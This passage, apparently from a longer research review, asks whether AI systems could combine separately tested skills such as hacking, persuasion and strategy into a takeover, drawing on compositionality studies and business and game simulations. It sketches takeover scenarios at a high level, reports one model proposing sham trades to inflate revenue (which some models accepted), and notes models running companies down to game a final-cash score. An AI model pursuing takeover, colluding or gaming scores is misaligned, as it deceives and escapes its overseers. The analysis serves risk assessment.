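The study gives real-world support to Kremer's general point, but it doesn't measure an AI's composition gap. Humans still did some of the work, and an AI that could also do their part would remove that bottleneck. An agent may also save many small changes where a person would save one large one, so the 180% rise in activity may overstate the rise in useful work. The lack of extra use may be due to customers' limited time, which no improvement in production would fix. An AI attempting a takeover would face similar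 limits wherever it depended on people, since hired workers would install servers and drive lorries no faster than they do now.

### Parts that change one another

Multiplying test scores assumes that each part stays as difficult as it was in its test. The correct formula for a sequence is

P(all succeed) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × …

and the later terms may differ greatly from the scores in separate tests. Some parts make others easier. An AI that had broken into an official's email could write far more persuasive messages to that official's colleagues, and one that had raised money could buy a hacking tool instead of inventing it.

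Other parts make later parts harder even when they succeed. A persuasion campaign might win thousands of supporters but also lead a government to check its networks and warn its staff about strange messages. If that cut the chance of breaking in from 90% to 60%, the five-skill plan would succeed about 39% of the time, below the apparent minimum of 50%. The AI could break in before starting the campaign, but it would then have to stay hidden while the campaign put the defenders on guard. Separate tests of hacking and persuasion can't measure this effect, because the defenders in the hacking test haven't seen the campaign.

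## Experiments that train the parts and test the whole

Psychologists have long studied how well separately practised skills combine by training people on the parts of a task, testing them on the whole, and comparing them with people who practised the whole from the start. AI researchers now do the same with language models. None of the experiments described here involves a takeover, or even hacking and persuasion together. The tasks include steering a robot while watching for enemy vehicles, rearranging a list of numbers, and solving two maths problems that a computer has joined into one.

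### People who practise the parts first

In 1963, the psychologists James Naylor and George Briggs proposed that the best way to train depends on how hard each part of a task is and how tightly the parts depend on one another. They expected harder parts to favour part-task practice when the parts are loosely connected, because the learner can concentrate on one at a time, and whole-task practice when the parts are tightly connected. A mechanic can learn to change a tyre one day and the oil the next, but a pilot landing in a gusty crosswind can't learn the rudder and the throttle separately, because moving one changes how the pilot must use the other.

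*Effectiveness of Part-Task Training and Increasing-Difficulty Training Strategies* (Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues, 2013) pooled the results of earlier experiments on this question. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance* (Plott, McDermott and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report that Wickens helped to write, adds some later experiments to these results, for a total of 65 comparisons from 22 studies. In each comparison, one group practised the parts, another practised the whole, and both then attempted the whole.

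The table gives two measures. The transfer ratio is the first group's performance divided by the second's, so 0.71 means the people who practised the parts did 29% worse. Hedges' g is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by how much individual scores typically vary.

| How the training divided the task | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All part-task training | 0.87 | −0.06 |
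| Parts that people perform one after another | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Parts that people perform at the same time | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Whole task kept together, with the emphasis moving from part to part | 1.27 | +0.74 |

The overall figures look inconsistent partly because only 35 of the comparisons had enough data to calculate g. The last row, a comparison with fixed-difficulty training, suggests that learners can concentrate on one part while still practising the whole.

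These results partly support Naylor and Briggs. Doing two things at once requires dividing attention, a skill people can't practise on either part alone. But parts can also depend on each other when they come one after another, as when a builder works from an architect's mistaken drawing. The table doesn't separate sequences like that from those whose parts depend less on each other.

In one of the Army experiments, people steered a small robot vehicle by remote control while spotting other vehicles and deciding whether they were friendly, hostile or neutral. They trained in a simulator and took the test with a real robot a week later. Those who had practised driving, spotting and identifying separately did as well as those who had practised everything together. Another group practised the parts in the simulator and then again with the real robot. They had fewer collisions and spent 46% less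 time on the robot during the test than the other groups, although their extra practice included only three short drives. In this experiment, the change from a simulator to a real robot seems to have affected performance more than the change from separate skills to the whole task.

Practising the parts of a task sometimes works better than practising the whole. In a study by So, Proctor and colleagues (2013), people who learned to operate a simulated hydraulic excavator by practising the parts retained the skill better.

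A takeover would include both kinds of division. An AI would have to earn money before renting servers, but it would have to recruit allies and avoid investigators at the same time. The human results may exaggerate how hard it would be for an AI to do several jobs at once, since it could give each job to a separate copy instead of dividing its attention. The copies could still spoil one another's work, as Sumner's copies of Claude did until he had their instructions changed.

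The US Air Force's Red Flag exercise lets crews practise the whole task of air combat after they have learned the parts, such as flying, navigating and using their weapons. The Air Force started it in 1975 at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, after studies of air combat suggested that pilots were in most danger during their first ten missions. Crews fight large mock battles against "aggressor" pilots who imitate a likely enemy, which gives them something like those first ten missions without real enemy fire.

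The reasoning behind Red Flag supports the sceptics, since it implies that pilots who had trained thoroughly in the separate skills were still dying from inexperience. The combat records don't prove that inexperience was the cause, because weaker pilots may have died early and left better ones to fly the later missions. Red Flag's designers could also draw on records of many real air battles, while the designers of a takeover exercise would have no such records.

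### Early tests of language models

Press and colleagues (2022) asked language models questions that require two facts, such as who won a golf tournament in the year a certain singer was born. They counted how often a model got the combined question wrong after answering both parts correctly, and called this the "compositionality gap". For the GPT-3 family, the gap was about 40% and didn't shrink as the models got larger, but it narrowed when the models wrote out the intermediate steps.

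In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues represented tasks such as long multiplication as networks of small calculations. The models' accuracy fell steeply as these networks grew. The researchers suspected that the models were recognising pieces of problems from their training data instead of working through the whole procedure.

Both papers tested models that are now several generations old. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, and the growth in METR's time horizons suggests that newer models can complete much longer multi-step tasks.

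Skill-Mix (2023) tested whether a model could write a short passage on a given topic that used several named skills at once, such as a metaphor and a particular kind of faulty argument. The testers picked the skills at random from a long list, so most combinations were unlikely to have appeared in the model's training data. Haoyu Zhao and colleagues (2024) later trained smaller models on passages that combined two or three skills, and the models got better at combining four or five.

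### What training on single skills leaves out

The early tests measured finished models, so they couldn't separate the effects of different kinds of practice. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gave one copy of a small model practice at single operations and another copy practice at sequences of operations. Both copies had the same number of training steps. The tasks came from computer science, and the simplest used an array, which is a numbered list. Suppose the list is [1, 2, 3], and its positions are numbered from 0. One of their examples has three steps:

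1. Insert 4 at position 2, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3].
2. Delete the number at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3].
3. Insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

A model practising single operations would see something like step 1 alone. A model practising sequences gets all three instructions and scores a point only if its final list is right. If it puts the 4 at the end in step 1 and does everything else correctly, it finishes with [2, 5, 3, 4] and scores nothing.

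He and colleagues trained the models on small problems and tested them on larger ones, in order to study three sources of difficulty:

- **Longer chains.** The model repeated one operation, insertion, many times. Practice at single insertions helped only slightly, while practice at sequences helped a good deal more.
- **Switching skills.** The model had to mix insertions with deletions. Practice at single operations gave little or no improvement over the original model, and the same was true of models from two other families.
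- **Distant dependencies.** The model built a segment tree, which stores results for different sections of a list, so it had to combine results that it might have worked out much earlier. Nearly every version could do the single steps. The copy that had practised only those steps soon fell to almost zero accuracy as the problems grew. The copy that had practised whole problems did much better, but it also got sharply worse on large ones.

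Models that had practised sequences were also about as good at single operations as models that had practised only single operations. The researchers found the same pattern in a small trial with software tools. Practising requests that needed one tool improved models little at requests that needed several, but practising with several tools helped with both.

*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, found a similar failure. It used reinforcement learning to train models on two skills, leaving out any problem that required both. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but almost always failed to combine them. They did better when the two skills were conceptually close and training had strengthened both enough.

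Accumulating errors explain part of the failure, as with any long chain of steps. He and colleagues add that a long task can put a model in situations that were rare when it practised the parts. Their mathematical bound is

chance of failing the whole ≤ C × error rate on the parts

where C measures how much more often a situation comes up in the whole task than in the part-task practice, taking the worst case. C can't be smaller than the number of steps if the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake.

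A model's score on the parts can overstate how well it will do on the whole task if the cases it fails at are more common there. Suppose a model gets 99% of its practice examples right and always fails at the remaining 1%, which are all of one awkward kind. If each step of a 20-step task has a 1% chance of being of that kind, the model completes the task about 82% of the time. If the chance is 10%, it completes the task only about 12% of the time.

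In tasks like the segment tree, a model can do every part perfectly and still fail the whole task, because at some points several operations are ready to be done and it has to choose one. Exercises with a single operation never require that choice. A takeover would require such choices constantly. An AI with some money and a stolen password would have to decide what to do next, and tests of fundraising and hacking wouldn't measure how well it chose.

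Transfer from the whole task to its parts is easier to explain. If a mistake in the first step ruins the task, a model that usually completes the task must usually get that step right.

### Practice on small combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model made-up functions that change strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g repeats its first letter, g turns "cat" into "ccat", and f turns that into "tacc". They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on problems that combined two functions. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it hadn't seen together, and to handle chains of more than two. Training it to imitate correct solutions didn't have the same effect.

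*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers chained modular arithmetic problems so that the answer to one went into the next. They trained models on worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought large gains when the worked solutions included two-part problems, but none when they covered only single problems, even though the model could do every part.

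The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. One possible explanation is that a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, and Yuan and colleagues' model may have solved two-part problems often enough to start learning. A model that failed every attempt at a simulated takeover would have the same difficulty, and might first need to practise smaller combinations of skills that it sometimes got right.

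Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, made such combinations out of ordinary maths problems. One of their examples starts with the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The two values are 2 and 5, so the sum, X, is 7. The second problem is to simplify

2((5p + Y) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9)

where Y is 6 less than X. Y is therefore 1, and the answer is 16p − 31. A model that found only one of the two values of n would get the wrong X, and so the wrong final answer, even if its algebra was perfect. A program checks only the final answer, but that was almost enough to ensure that the model had solved the first problem too. Only 0.43% of the attempts that the researchers analysed reached the right answer from a wrong X.

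The researchers used Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on single problems and another on two-part problems, then tested both on three-part problems, which neither had practised.

| Model size | Three-part accuracy after training on single problems | Three-part accuracy after training on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27% | 69.39% |
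| 8 billion | 46.42% | 73.73% |
| 14 billion | 70.09% | 80.35% |
| 30 billion | 58.49% | 78.38% |

Some of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at the individual problems. On six standard tests that don't join problems together, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 29 points on the three-part problems. The comparison is rough because the standard tests are different and mostly harder, but it suggests that the model also learned something about carrying a result from one problem to the next.

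Two further experiments support the interpretation that the benefit came from having to find the value of X and then use it. A model trained on the same pairs of problems, placed side by side without making the second depend on the first, averaged 24.8% on the standard tests, compared with 30.3% after training on an equal number of properly joined problems. When the researchers gave the model the value of X, it averaged 28.0%, about the same as after training on single problems.

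Training on single problems did help with combinations, however. Xu and colleagues compared two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the one with extra reinforcement learning on ordinary maths problems scored 2.3 points higher on single problems and 6.6 points higher on joined ones. Both versions already had training in mathematical reasoning, and an ordinary maths problem usually takes several steps, so the extra training probably included some practice at combining. A defender of the takeover argument could say that most of the work developers train AI systems to do probably includes such practice too.

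### New combinations of the same length

A model that goes from two-part to three-part problems may only have learned to repeat a procedure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tried to distinguish this from combining skills in a new way. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player reaches a target by using each given number once with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. With 4, 3, 2 and 2, for example, a player can reach 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The player must work out which operations to use and in what order, whereas the array task supplies both.

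The models practised on puzzles with three or four numbers. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the smallest model found at least one correct answer for 68% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% of puzzles with six. Allowing 32 attempts is generous, and the models took much longer to become reliable at a new pattern than to produce it for the first time.

Park and colleagues tested new combinations of the same length by removing every practice puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with all the four-number solutions built from that form. The model still learned to use those patterns. Before training, it could write expressions of that form but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle. It seems to have learned when to use the pattern by practising other patterns.

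Some patterns stayed difficult, such as dividing one number by an expression containing the other three. With 8, 3, 8 and 3, for example, a player can reach 24 as 8/(3 − 8/3). The bracket equals one third, and dividing 8 by one third gives 24. A model writing this answer from left to right has to choose the first division before it has written the expression in the bracket. When the smallest model gave four-number answers of this form, 61% were correct, compared with 88% when both sides of the division had two numbers. The gap was smaller in the largest model, at 80% and 91%.

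Park and colleagues call this the lookahead bottleneck. An AI attempting a takeover might make similar commitments, such as spending most of its money on a site before knowing whether it could recruit people to run it. But a commercial project that requires early investment would also give an AI some practice at making such commitments.

### When examples of the parts make things worse

An AI can also learn from examples in its instructions, without any change to its parameters. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 openly available models, which had to work out the meaning of symbols from examples. A star before two words meant "replace each word with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" became "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words meant "swap them", so "Sad Less #" became "Less Sad". With both symbols, "* Rich Humble #" should become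 "Proud Poor".

Examples of the complete task helped, but adding more examples of the separate parts usually made performance worse. When the researchers raised the number of examples for each part from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5%. The models often treated a request with both symbols as if it had only one. The more examples they had of replacing words with opposites, the more likely they were to do only that, without swapping.

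Showing intermediate steps didn't reliably solve the problem. Given "* Grow Respect #", a model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It then swapped the words but also replaced them with their opposites again, producing "Respect Grow". Liu and colleagues got better results by labelling each example with its place in the sequence. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek averaged 58.2% accuracy with ordinary examples and 75.1% with labelled ones.

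An AI that kept notes from separate jobs could have a similar problem. If it had one file of successful sales conversations and another of successful break-ins, it couldn't work out from them which lessons applied at a given point in a plan that involved both. Good labels might make this clear, but somebody who understood the plan would have to write them. Liu and colleagues didn't test the most powerful models of the time, which may have been better at recognising how the examples fitted together.

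### Practice at combining in general

In these experiments, models that could do every part often failed at the whole, and training on combinations removed much of the failure. This counts against the defenders' claim that combining the subskills needs no further ability. But a model that needs some practice at combining skills may not need practice at the particular combination that takeover requires. Somebody who has organised weddings, conferences and house moves could probably organise a first festival, while somebody who has only booked rooms and hired caterers on separate occasions might struggle.

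A defender can therefore revise the claim to say that AI systems learn to combine skills in ordinary work and could use that ability in a takeover. A sceptic of the revised claim has to argue that practice at other combinations wouldn't carry over to a takeover.

Some of the skill of combining carries over to new tasks. Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained to combine string functions also got better at combining operations in Countdown without practising those combinations, though it had to know the separate operations already. When Haoyu Zhao and colleagues trained models to combine one group of writing skills, the models also got better at combining skills from a group left out of the training. Xu and colleagues trained a model on physics problems joined to maths problems, and it averaged 32.6% on the six standard tests, compared with 29.5% for a model trained on maths and then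 on physics.

He and colleagues found that practice at combining skills brought models only modest gains on problems that combined familiar skills with a new one, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem. The results from *OMEGA* also suggest that similar skills are easier to combine, and hacking and persuasion aren't very similar.

Combining two subskills may itself be a skill that an AI has to learn. An AI that used an official's hacked email to persuade her colleagues would have to choose details that made its messages convincing without revealing where it had found them. It would not practise this in a hacking exercise that ends when it controls the machine, or in a persuasion exercise that measures only how much someone's opinion changed. Legitimate work such as negotiating for companies might teach an AI part of this skill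 without any hacking, since a negotiator may know confidential facts about the other side and have to avoid revealing them.

Current commercial systems have also had more practice at combining skills than most of the models in these experiments. He and colleagues avoided models with heavy training in reasoning so that they could see what their own training added. Among the training experiments that published model sizes, the largest model had 30 billion parameters. A leading system that has trained on long software tasks has practised many sequences in which each step depends on the last. The failures of small models that practised only single operations are therefore poor evidence that such a system would fail, though they are better evidence of what a developer should expect from training on isolated skills alone.

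### From puzzles to opponents

In the puzzles, each step passes an exact result to the next, such as a list of numbers that is either right or wrong and that the model can see in full. When the next step depends on a person, the result is less definite. An AI that had spent a month winning over a bank manager wouldn't know exactly how much he trusted it, and might find out only when he refused a request. We don't know whether the findings from puzzles carry over to this kind of work, because none of these training experiments included a step whose result the model had to guess.

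A single mistake is also more likely to cause failure in the puzzles than in most real work. One wrong number in the array task makes the whole answer wrong, whereas an AI that had offended one supplier could go to another.

Opponents make the largest difference. He and colleagues' bound assumes that each kind of situation comes up with a fixed frequency in the whole task, but an opponent who has found a situation the model handles badly can make it come up more often. In the invented 20-step example, the model always failed at one kind of step, and it completed the whole task about 12% of the time when that kind made up a tenth of the steps. If an opponent could raise the share to three tenths, the model would complete the task less than once in a thousand attempts, even though its score on the parts would not change.

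Human defenders would first have to find the weakness. A security team that had dealt only with human criminals might look for signs of tiredness or greed that an AI wouldn't show. Like the AI, the defenders would have no experience of a takeover and would have to combine separate skills for the first time, with investigators, banks and network engineers working together against an unfamiliar opponent.

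## Whether strategy is a separate skill that needs its own practice

In most of the puzzle experiments, researchers chose which skills a model had to combine, and often in what order. An AI attempting a takeover would have to make these choices itself. Some writers think this kind of strategic judgement determines whether an AI can combine its other skills. On this view, an AI that was poor at strategy couldn't combine them even if it was very good at hacking.

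*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay by a writer who uses the name benwr, ranks strategy above every other ability. It concerns "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. Among people, the essay associates this skill with the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen. At present, it includes at least:

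- predicting the world in some broad area, and especially what individuals and groups will do
- social skills, such as persuasion, manipulation, delegation and building coalitions
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and adjusting the plans as situations change.

Strategy ranks first because a strategist can get other abilities from somebody else. An AI that was bad at solving a Rubik's Cube by hand could pay or persuade a person to solve it. An AI could therefore be dangerous long before it matches humans at everything, and people who wait for that may be watching for the wrong event. The author is especially afraid of efforts to build "CEO-bots", because business competition would reward skill at strategy.

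Strategic skill in this sense depends on circumstances. An agent confined to a simulation that can't affect the real world has no strategic power, however clever it is. One reader objected that people will have AI helpers too, which raises the standard an AI has to beat. The author agreed, but expected AI systems to be able to copy many of the methods that made people stronger. Another reader doubted that even the most capable groups of people have much power without a lot of money.

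The definition of strategy is broad enough to include persuasion and fundraising, which are already subskills of takeover. It adds the ability to predict how opponents will react and to change a long plan in response, which tests of hacking or persuasion alone hardly measure.

### How soon a strategist learns the result

Engineers usually find out much sooner than strategists whether their work is any good. A software test that takes five minutes can run about 105,000 times a year on one computer, while a five-year plan produces one result in five years. A developer could have a model run a thousand companies at once, but the results would take five years to arrive, and by then the model would be badly out of date. The companies would also have gone through the same booms and slumps, so some of their successes and failures would have the same cause.

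Knight Lee (2024) argues in *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning an AI that can do most of what people can do) may be bad at strategy because developers can train an AI well only in what they can evaluate. Lee argues that the only way to evaluate long-term judgement is to let the AI decide something, then wait years to see whether its goals have advanced.

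Lee adds an argument from evolution. Natural selection had hundreds of thousands of years to improve human judgement, but it gave people little talent for engineering, because only one person had to invent the spear and everyone else could copy it. Similarly, most people can't add two seven-digit numbers in their heads, despite the brain's enormous computing power, because their ancestors never needed to. An early AGI might therefore overtake people at engineering, as calculators do at addition, while remaining worse at strategy. Lee acknowledges that this is speculation, and human judgement evolved for survival in small groups, which may not help much in running a government.

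Lee also doesn't think a poor strategist would be safe. An AI that could build self-replicating machines might take over with no more strategic ability than a chatbot has, or it might build a second AI that was a better strategist. If so, a large enough advantage in one subskill could make up for weak strategy.

In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman describe a further difficulty for reinforcement learning. If a model gets a score only at the end of a task, it is less likely to get one the more steps the task has. With a 1% chance of a dead end at each step, it would get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts.

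A developer would therefore need a huge number of attempts before the model had any success to learn from. Programs that learn chess avoid much of this problem because the rules allow few moves and the program can return to an earlier position to try a different move. A developer can't return a real company to an earlier state.

Scoring partial progress, such as each month's profit, would give faster feedback, but it would also penalize a strategy that loses money for three years to win a market.

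### Learning strategy without waiting for it

In reply to Lee, Seth Herd points out that people don't wait for the results of their own five-year plans either. They learn strategy mostly from stories of others who succeeded or failed, and an AI can read far more of these than any person.

Lee calls this a very good point but doubts that it goes far enough. People tell the stories that surprised them or confirmed their beliefs, and leave out details that don't fit. A reader needs some judgement to learn the right lesson, and Lee guesses that decades of study might make an unwise person one standard deviation wiser, a noticeable but not extraordinary improvement. The records relevant to takeover are also biased, because historians know most about the conspiracies that somebody exposed. An AI that studied them would learn more about how plots fail than about how to keep one secret.

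Lee also suggests that an AI with ordinary strategic intuition might still make superhuman decisions, because it would be less overconfident and could think for much longer about everything it might regret. In the later exchange with Herd, Lee was less sure that thinking for much longer would bring a big advantage. Longer thinking would help most when the relevant facts are available but hard to work through. It may add very little when the outcome depends on something unpredictable, such as whether a particular minister loses her temper.

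Models may still be able to practise strategy, though. A developer that trained a model on the records of companies it had run would be training strategy directly, but slowly. Simulation is much faster. An AI agent takes two to eight hours to play a full game of Civilization VI, a computer strategy game, so at five hours a game, one machine could play about 1,750 games a year. A 500-day run of the simulated company described below cost $265 with the most successful model. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) includes the Beer Game, a classic management exercise in which players order stock and have to wait to learn whether they ordered too much.

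These simulations are faster than real businesses but less realistic. *Business Arena* (2026) says that real markets have hidden conditions and no single correct course of action, while simplified ones are easier to score but leave out much of what makes business difficult. A model trained on a thousand simulated companies might learn to be patient and keep some money in reserve, which would be useful almost anywhere, but it might also learn the habits of simulated customers, which would be little use elsewhere. Testing finished models in simulations can't show which of these lessons a model would learn from training. To find out, a developer would have to train a model on simulated companies and then see whether it ran a real one any better.

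### Whether intelligence helps less over long periods

Barak and Edelman make a stronger claim than Lee. They think an AI's advantage over people would shrink as plans got longer, even if developers solved the training problem.

They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones by when anyone can judge the result. An engineer designing a bridge has a short-term goal, even if the bridge may stand for a century, because other engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A chief executive's strategy has a long-term goal because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that an AI could pursue long-term goals, but argue that it would have to outdo people who had powerful short-term AI. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a firm that AI runs entirely, and doubt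 that the second would have much of an advantage.

Barak and Edelman's reason is that events become harder to predict further ahead. Weather forecasters with powerful computers predict the next few days much better than a simple rule does, but their advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and politics, where many people react to one another. Past some point, a brilliant forecaster would do no better than an average one with a few sensible rules.

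Barak and Edelman also use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, companies would take their leaders from the top 0.1% of scorers. This is weak evidence about AI, because companies also choose leaders for their experience and contacts, and clever people may prefer medicine. The differences among Swedish men are also small compared with how much a future AI might differ from all of them.

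One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so showing that such strategies usually fail isn't enough. That is a fair objection to the essay's confident title. But the AI would have to know in advance which strategy would work, and the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman describe would make that hard. Another reader pointed out that some scientists pursue a programme for decades, while many companies care mainly about the next quarter.

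Parts of the essay are out of date. It questioned whether intelligence helps much with social manipulation, comparing it to talking a dog into giving up a bone, but models have since beaten champion debaters at changing people's minds. The essay was also written when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. Its central prediction, that AI would be much better as an engineer than as a chief executive, is still unsettled, and researchers have begun testing how well models run things.

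### Simulated companies

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models each run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. The company started with $1 million and no customers. The model set prices, bought advertising, paid for research and negotiated with large customers, and its score was the cash left at the end. It had to infer how satisfied customers were and what they would pay from sales records and complaints. Meanwhile, a competitor kept raising customers' expectations.

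Each model had three attempts, and only three models ever finished with more money than the company started with. The best result was Claude Fable 5's $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million once and went bankrupt in its other two attempts. A simple program that kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use made $15.8 million.

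This result supports Barak and Edelman's prediction that a few sensible rules would do as well as great sophistication over a long period, but less strongly than it first appears. The researchers had tried many versions of the rules in the simulation and reported the best one, while the models had no such rehearsal. The comparison is therefore partly between simple rules refined through trial and capable models new to the task, which fits Lee's emphasis on feedback better than it fits the claim that intelligence stops helping. Chen and colleagues also roughly estimate that a company could have made up to $2.2 billion. If that is even roughly right, the rules fell far short of what good strategy could achieve.

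The task was difficult for reasons besides its length. When the researchers cut the simulation to 50 days, none of the models finished with more than its starting cash, although a new company may need longer than that to earn back what it spends on finding customers. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the competitor made the task much easier. This matters for takeover because the opponents would try much harder than a simulated software firm.

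The scoring also encouraged odd behaviour, because only cash on day 500 counted. GPT-5.6 Sol's most successful company had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's lost all of its customers partway through, yet both could still score well. A real owner would want the business to continue after day 500, but a model trained on this score might instead become very good at closing companies profitably.

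Newer models did better in another simulation. In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run six firms that grew, roasted or sold coffee for 90 simulated days. The model under test ran one of the two roasters, and copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. As the model under test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369, while a program that followed sensible fixed rules earned $3,163. Three of the eight models tested earned less than the program.

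The leading models sold at higher prices, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also paid much less for its beans, so they seem to have gained from bargaining as well as planning. The results don't show how much models had improved since *CEO-Bench*, because 90 days of trading coffee may be easier than 500 days of building a software company. Neither simulation pitted an AI in charge against a human in charge with AI assistants, which is the contest Barak and Edelman describe.

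### Whether planning is cheap for an AI

In an online discussion of takeover plans, one commenter compared AIs with chess programs, which seem to switch plans with every move. Human armies need a simple plan everybody can follow, such as landing in northern France. An AI can keep far more in mind, so the commenter expected even a fairly weak one to pursue a thousand plans at once. The commenter also relayed an objection that this assumes planning is easy for language-model agents, when they are particularly weak at medium-term planning and recovering from setbacks. The first AIs that could threaten humanity might therefore plan less than a human conspirator would.

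The experiments with Civilization VI mostly support the reply. Each player in the game builds a civilisation over hundreds of turns and can win in several ways, including by conquest, science or religion. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 23 games in which a model played against the game's own computer opponents, and found that the models won three.

Unlike a chess program, which sees the whole board, these models saw only the information they requested. Their instructions included advice to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to winning, but the models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, yet in eight of them the model didn't check at all during the last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues don't claim that checking would have saved those games, but a player can't respond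 to a threat it hasn't noticed, and a thousand plans would need far more checking than one.

The models also wrote down what they meant to do over the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. The researchers gave one point for each intention a model carried out within ten turns and half a point for each it partly carried out. On average, the models scored about 58% of the possible points, and allowing 20 turns raised this only to 63%. Some of the shortfall may reflect sensible changes of plan, such as holding settlers back when an army is nearby, which the measure can't distinguish from neglect.

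These failures look fixable without years of strategic experience. A simple program could show the model its rivals' progress every 20 turns and remind it of its unfinished plans. This would be easy to add, though nobody has yet tested whether it would win more games. The models that played these games were also several months older than the ones that did well at selling coffee.

Changing plans often isn't necessarily a weakness. In *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in its best run and wrote down what it would do if things went wrong. The less successful Claude Opus 4.7 settled early on a strategy of spending little and protecting its cash. This compares only one run of each model, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

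Reaching agreements with an opponent may need separate practice. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models played one another in 54 matches of a two-player war game with hidden information. They sent many diplomatic messages but almost never reached an agreement. However, the sample is small, and the players had little to agree about because each could win only by destroying the other's base.

### Whether one system must hold every skill

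So far we have assumed that the strategist and the hacker are the same AI. One sceptic of AI takeover thinks they will probably be different AIs, and compares general AI systems to triathletes. The winner of an Olympic triathlon is rarely the best swimmer, cyclist or runner in the world, because each sport takes training time from the others and favours a different build. A relay team of three specialists would easily beat any triathlete.

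*How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* applies the same idea to a whole AI system, which might resemble a corporation, with a manager AI that gives each job to a specialist. The sceptic adds that the manager needn't be especially clever, just as the manager of a team of scientists needn't be the best scientist. If a manager rebelled, people could replace it and lose very little.

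In such a confederation, the manager combines the specialists' work, which is a problem for the sceptic whether combining is easy or hard. If a modest, easily replaced manager can do it, then combining skills is easy, as defenders of the takeover argument need it to be. If combining is hard, a good manager will be valuable and people will be slower to replace it. The sceptic could answer that managing a takeover is hard even though managing ordinary work is easy. The simple rules that won in *CEO-Bench* are consistent with that answer, since they worked in a simulation where somebody had been able to try many versions first.

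Combining skills is also usually harder than it is in a triathlon relay. The cyclist needs only a signal from the swimmer to start, but a hacker working with a persuader has to know which emails are worth stealing. The more the specialists need to know about one another's work, the less they gain from specialising.

Another critic of the takeover argument thinks specialisation would prevent takeover altogether, because an agent would have to be close to the best at all eight trained abilities on the defenders' list to gain control of the world. More intelligent people do better at all sorts of work, but practically nobody outperforms 99.9% of workers in all eight areas. If the abilities were unrelated, the chance of a given person doing so would be one in 10²⁴.

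The defender who drew up the list replied that skills in general-purpose AI models are closely related. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas a person typically improves in one or a few areas from one year to the next. The critic compared this to a child growing from 10 to 20, who also improves at everything and then has to choose a profession. After some clarification, the two agreed that an unspecialised AI might surpass every human at all of these skills. The critic doubted only that one AI would also surpass all the other AIs.

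Results since then support the defender on the narrower point. General-purpose models have led in programming, hacking and persuasion, but they don't improve equally at everything. In the coffee simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 earned about a third as much as Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, though it cost nearly four times as much to run.

A general AI wouldn't have to be the best at everything. An AI that plays chess badly can run a chess program, and a developer or the AI itself can give each copy of one model a different job. The copies can specialise without having different abilities. One copy would still have to decide what the others should do and when, or the copies would need some way of deciding this together.

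If other developers' AIs supplied the missing skills, the strategist would also need those AIs to cooperate. Sugiura and colleagues tested something similar by giving both coffee roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms sell the same goods back and forth at inflated prices, so that both could report more revenue. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, but other models often accepted. A strategist planning a takeover would have to ask a specialist for help without knowing whether it would accept or refuse, and a specialist that refused could also report the proposal.

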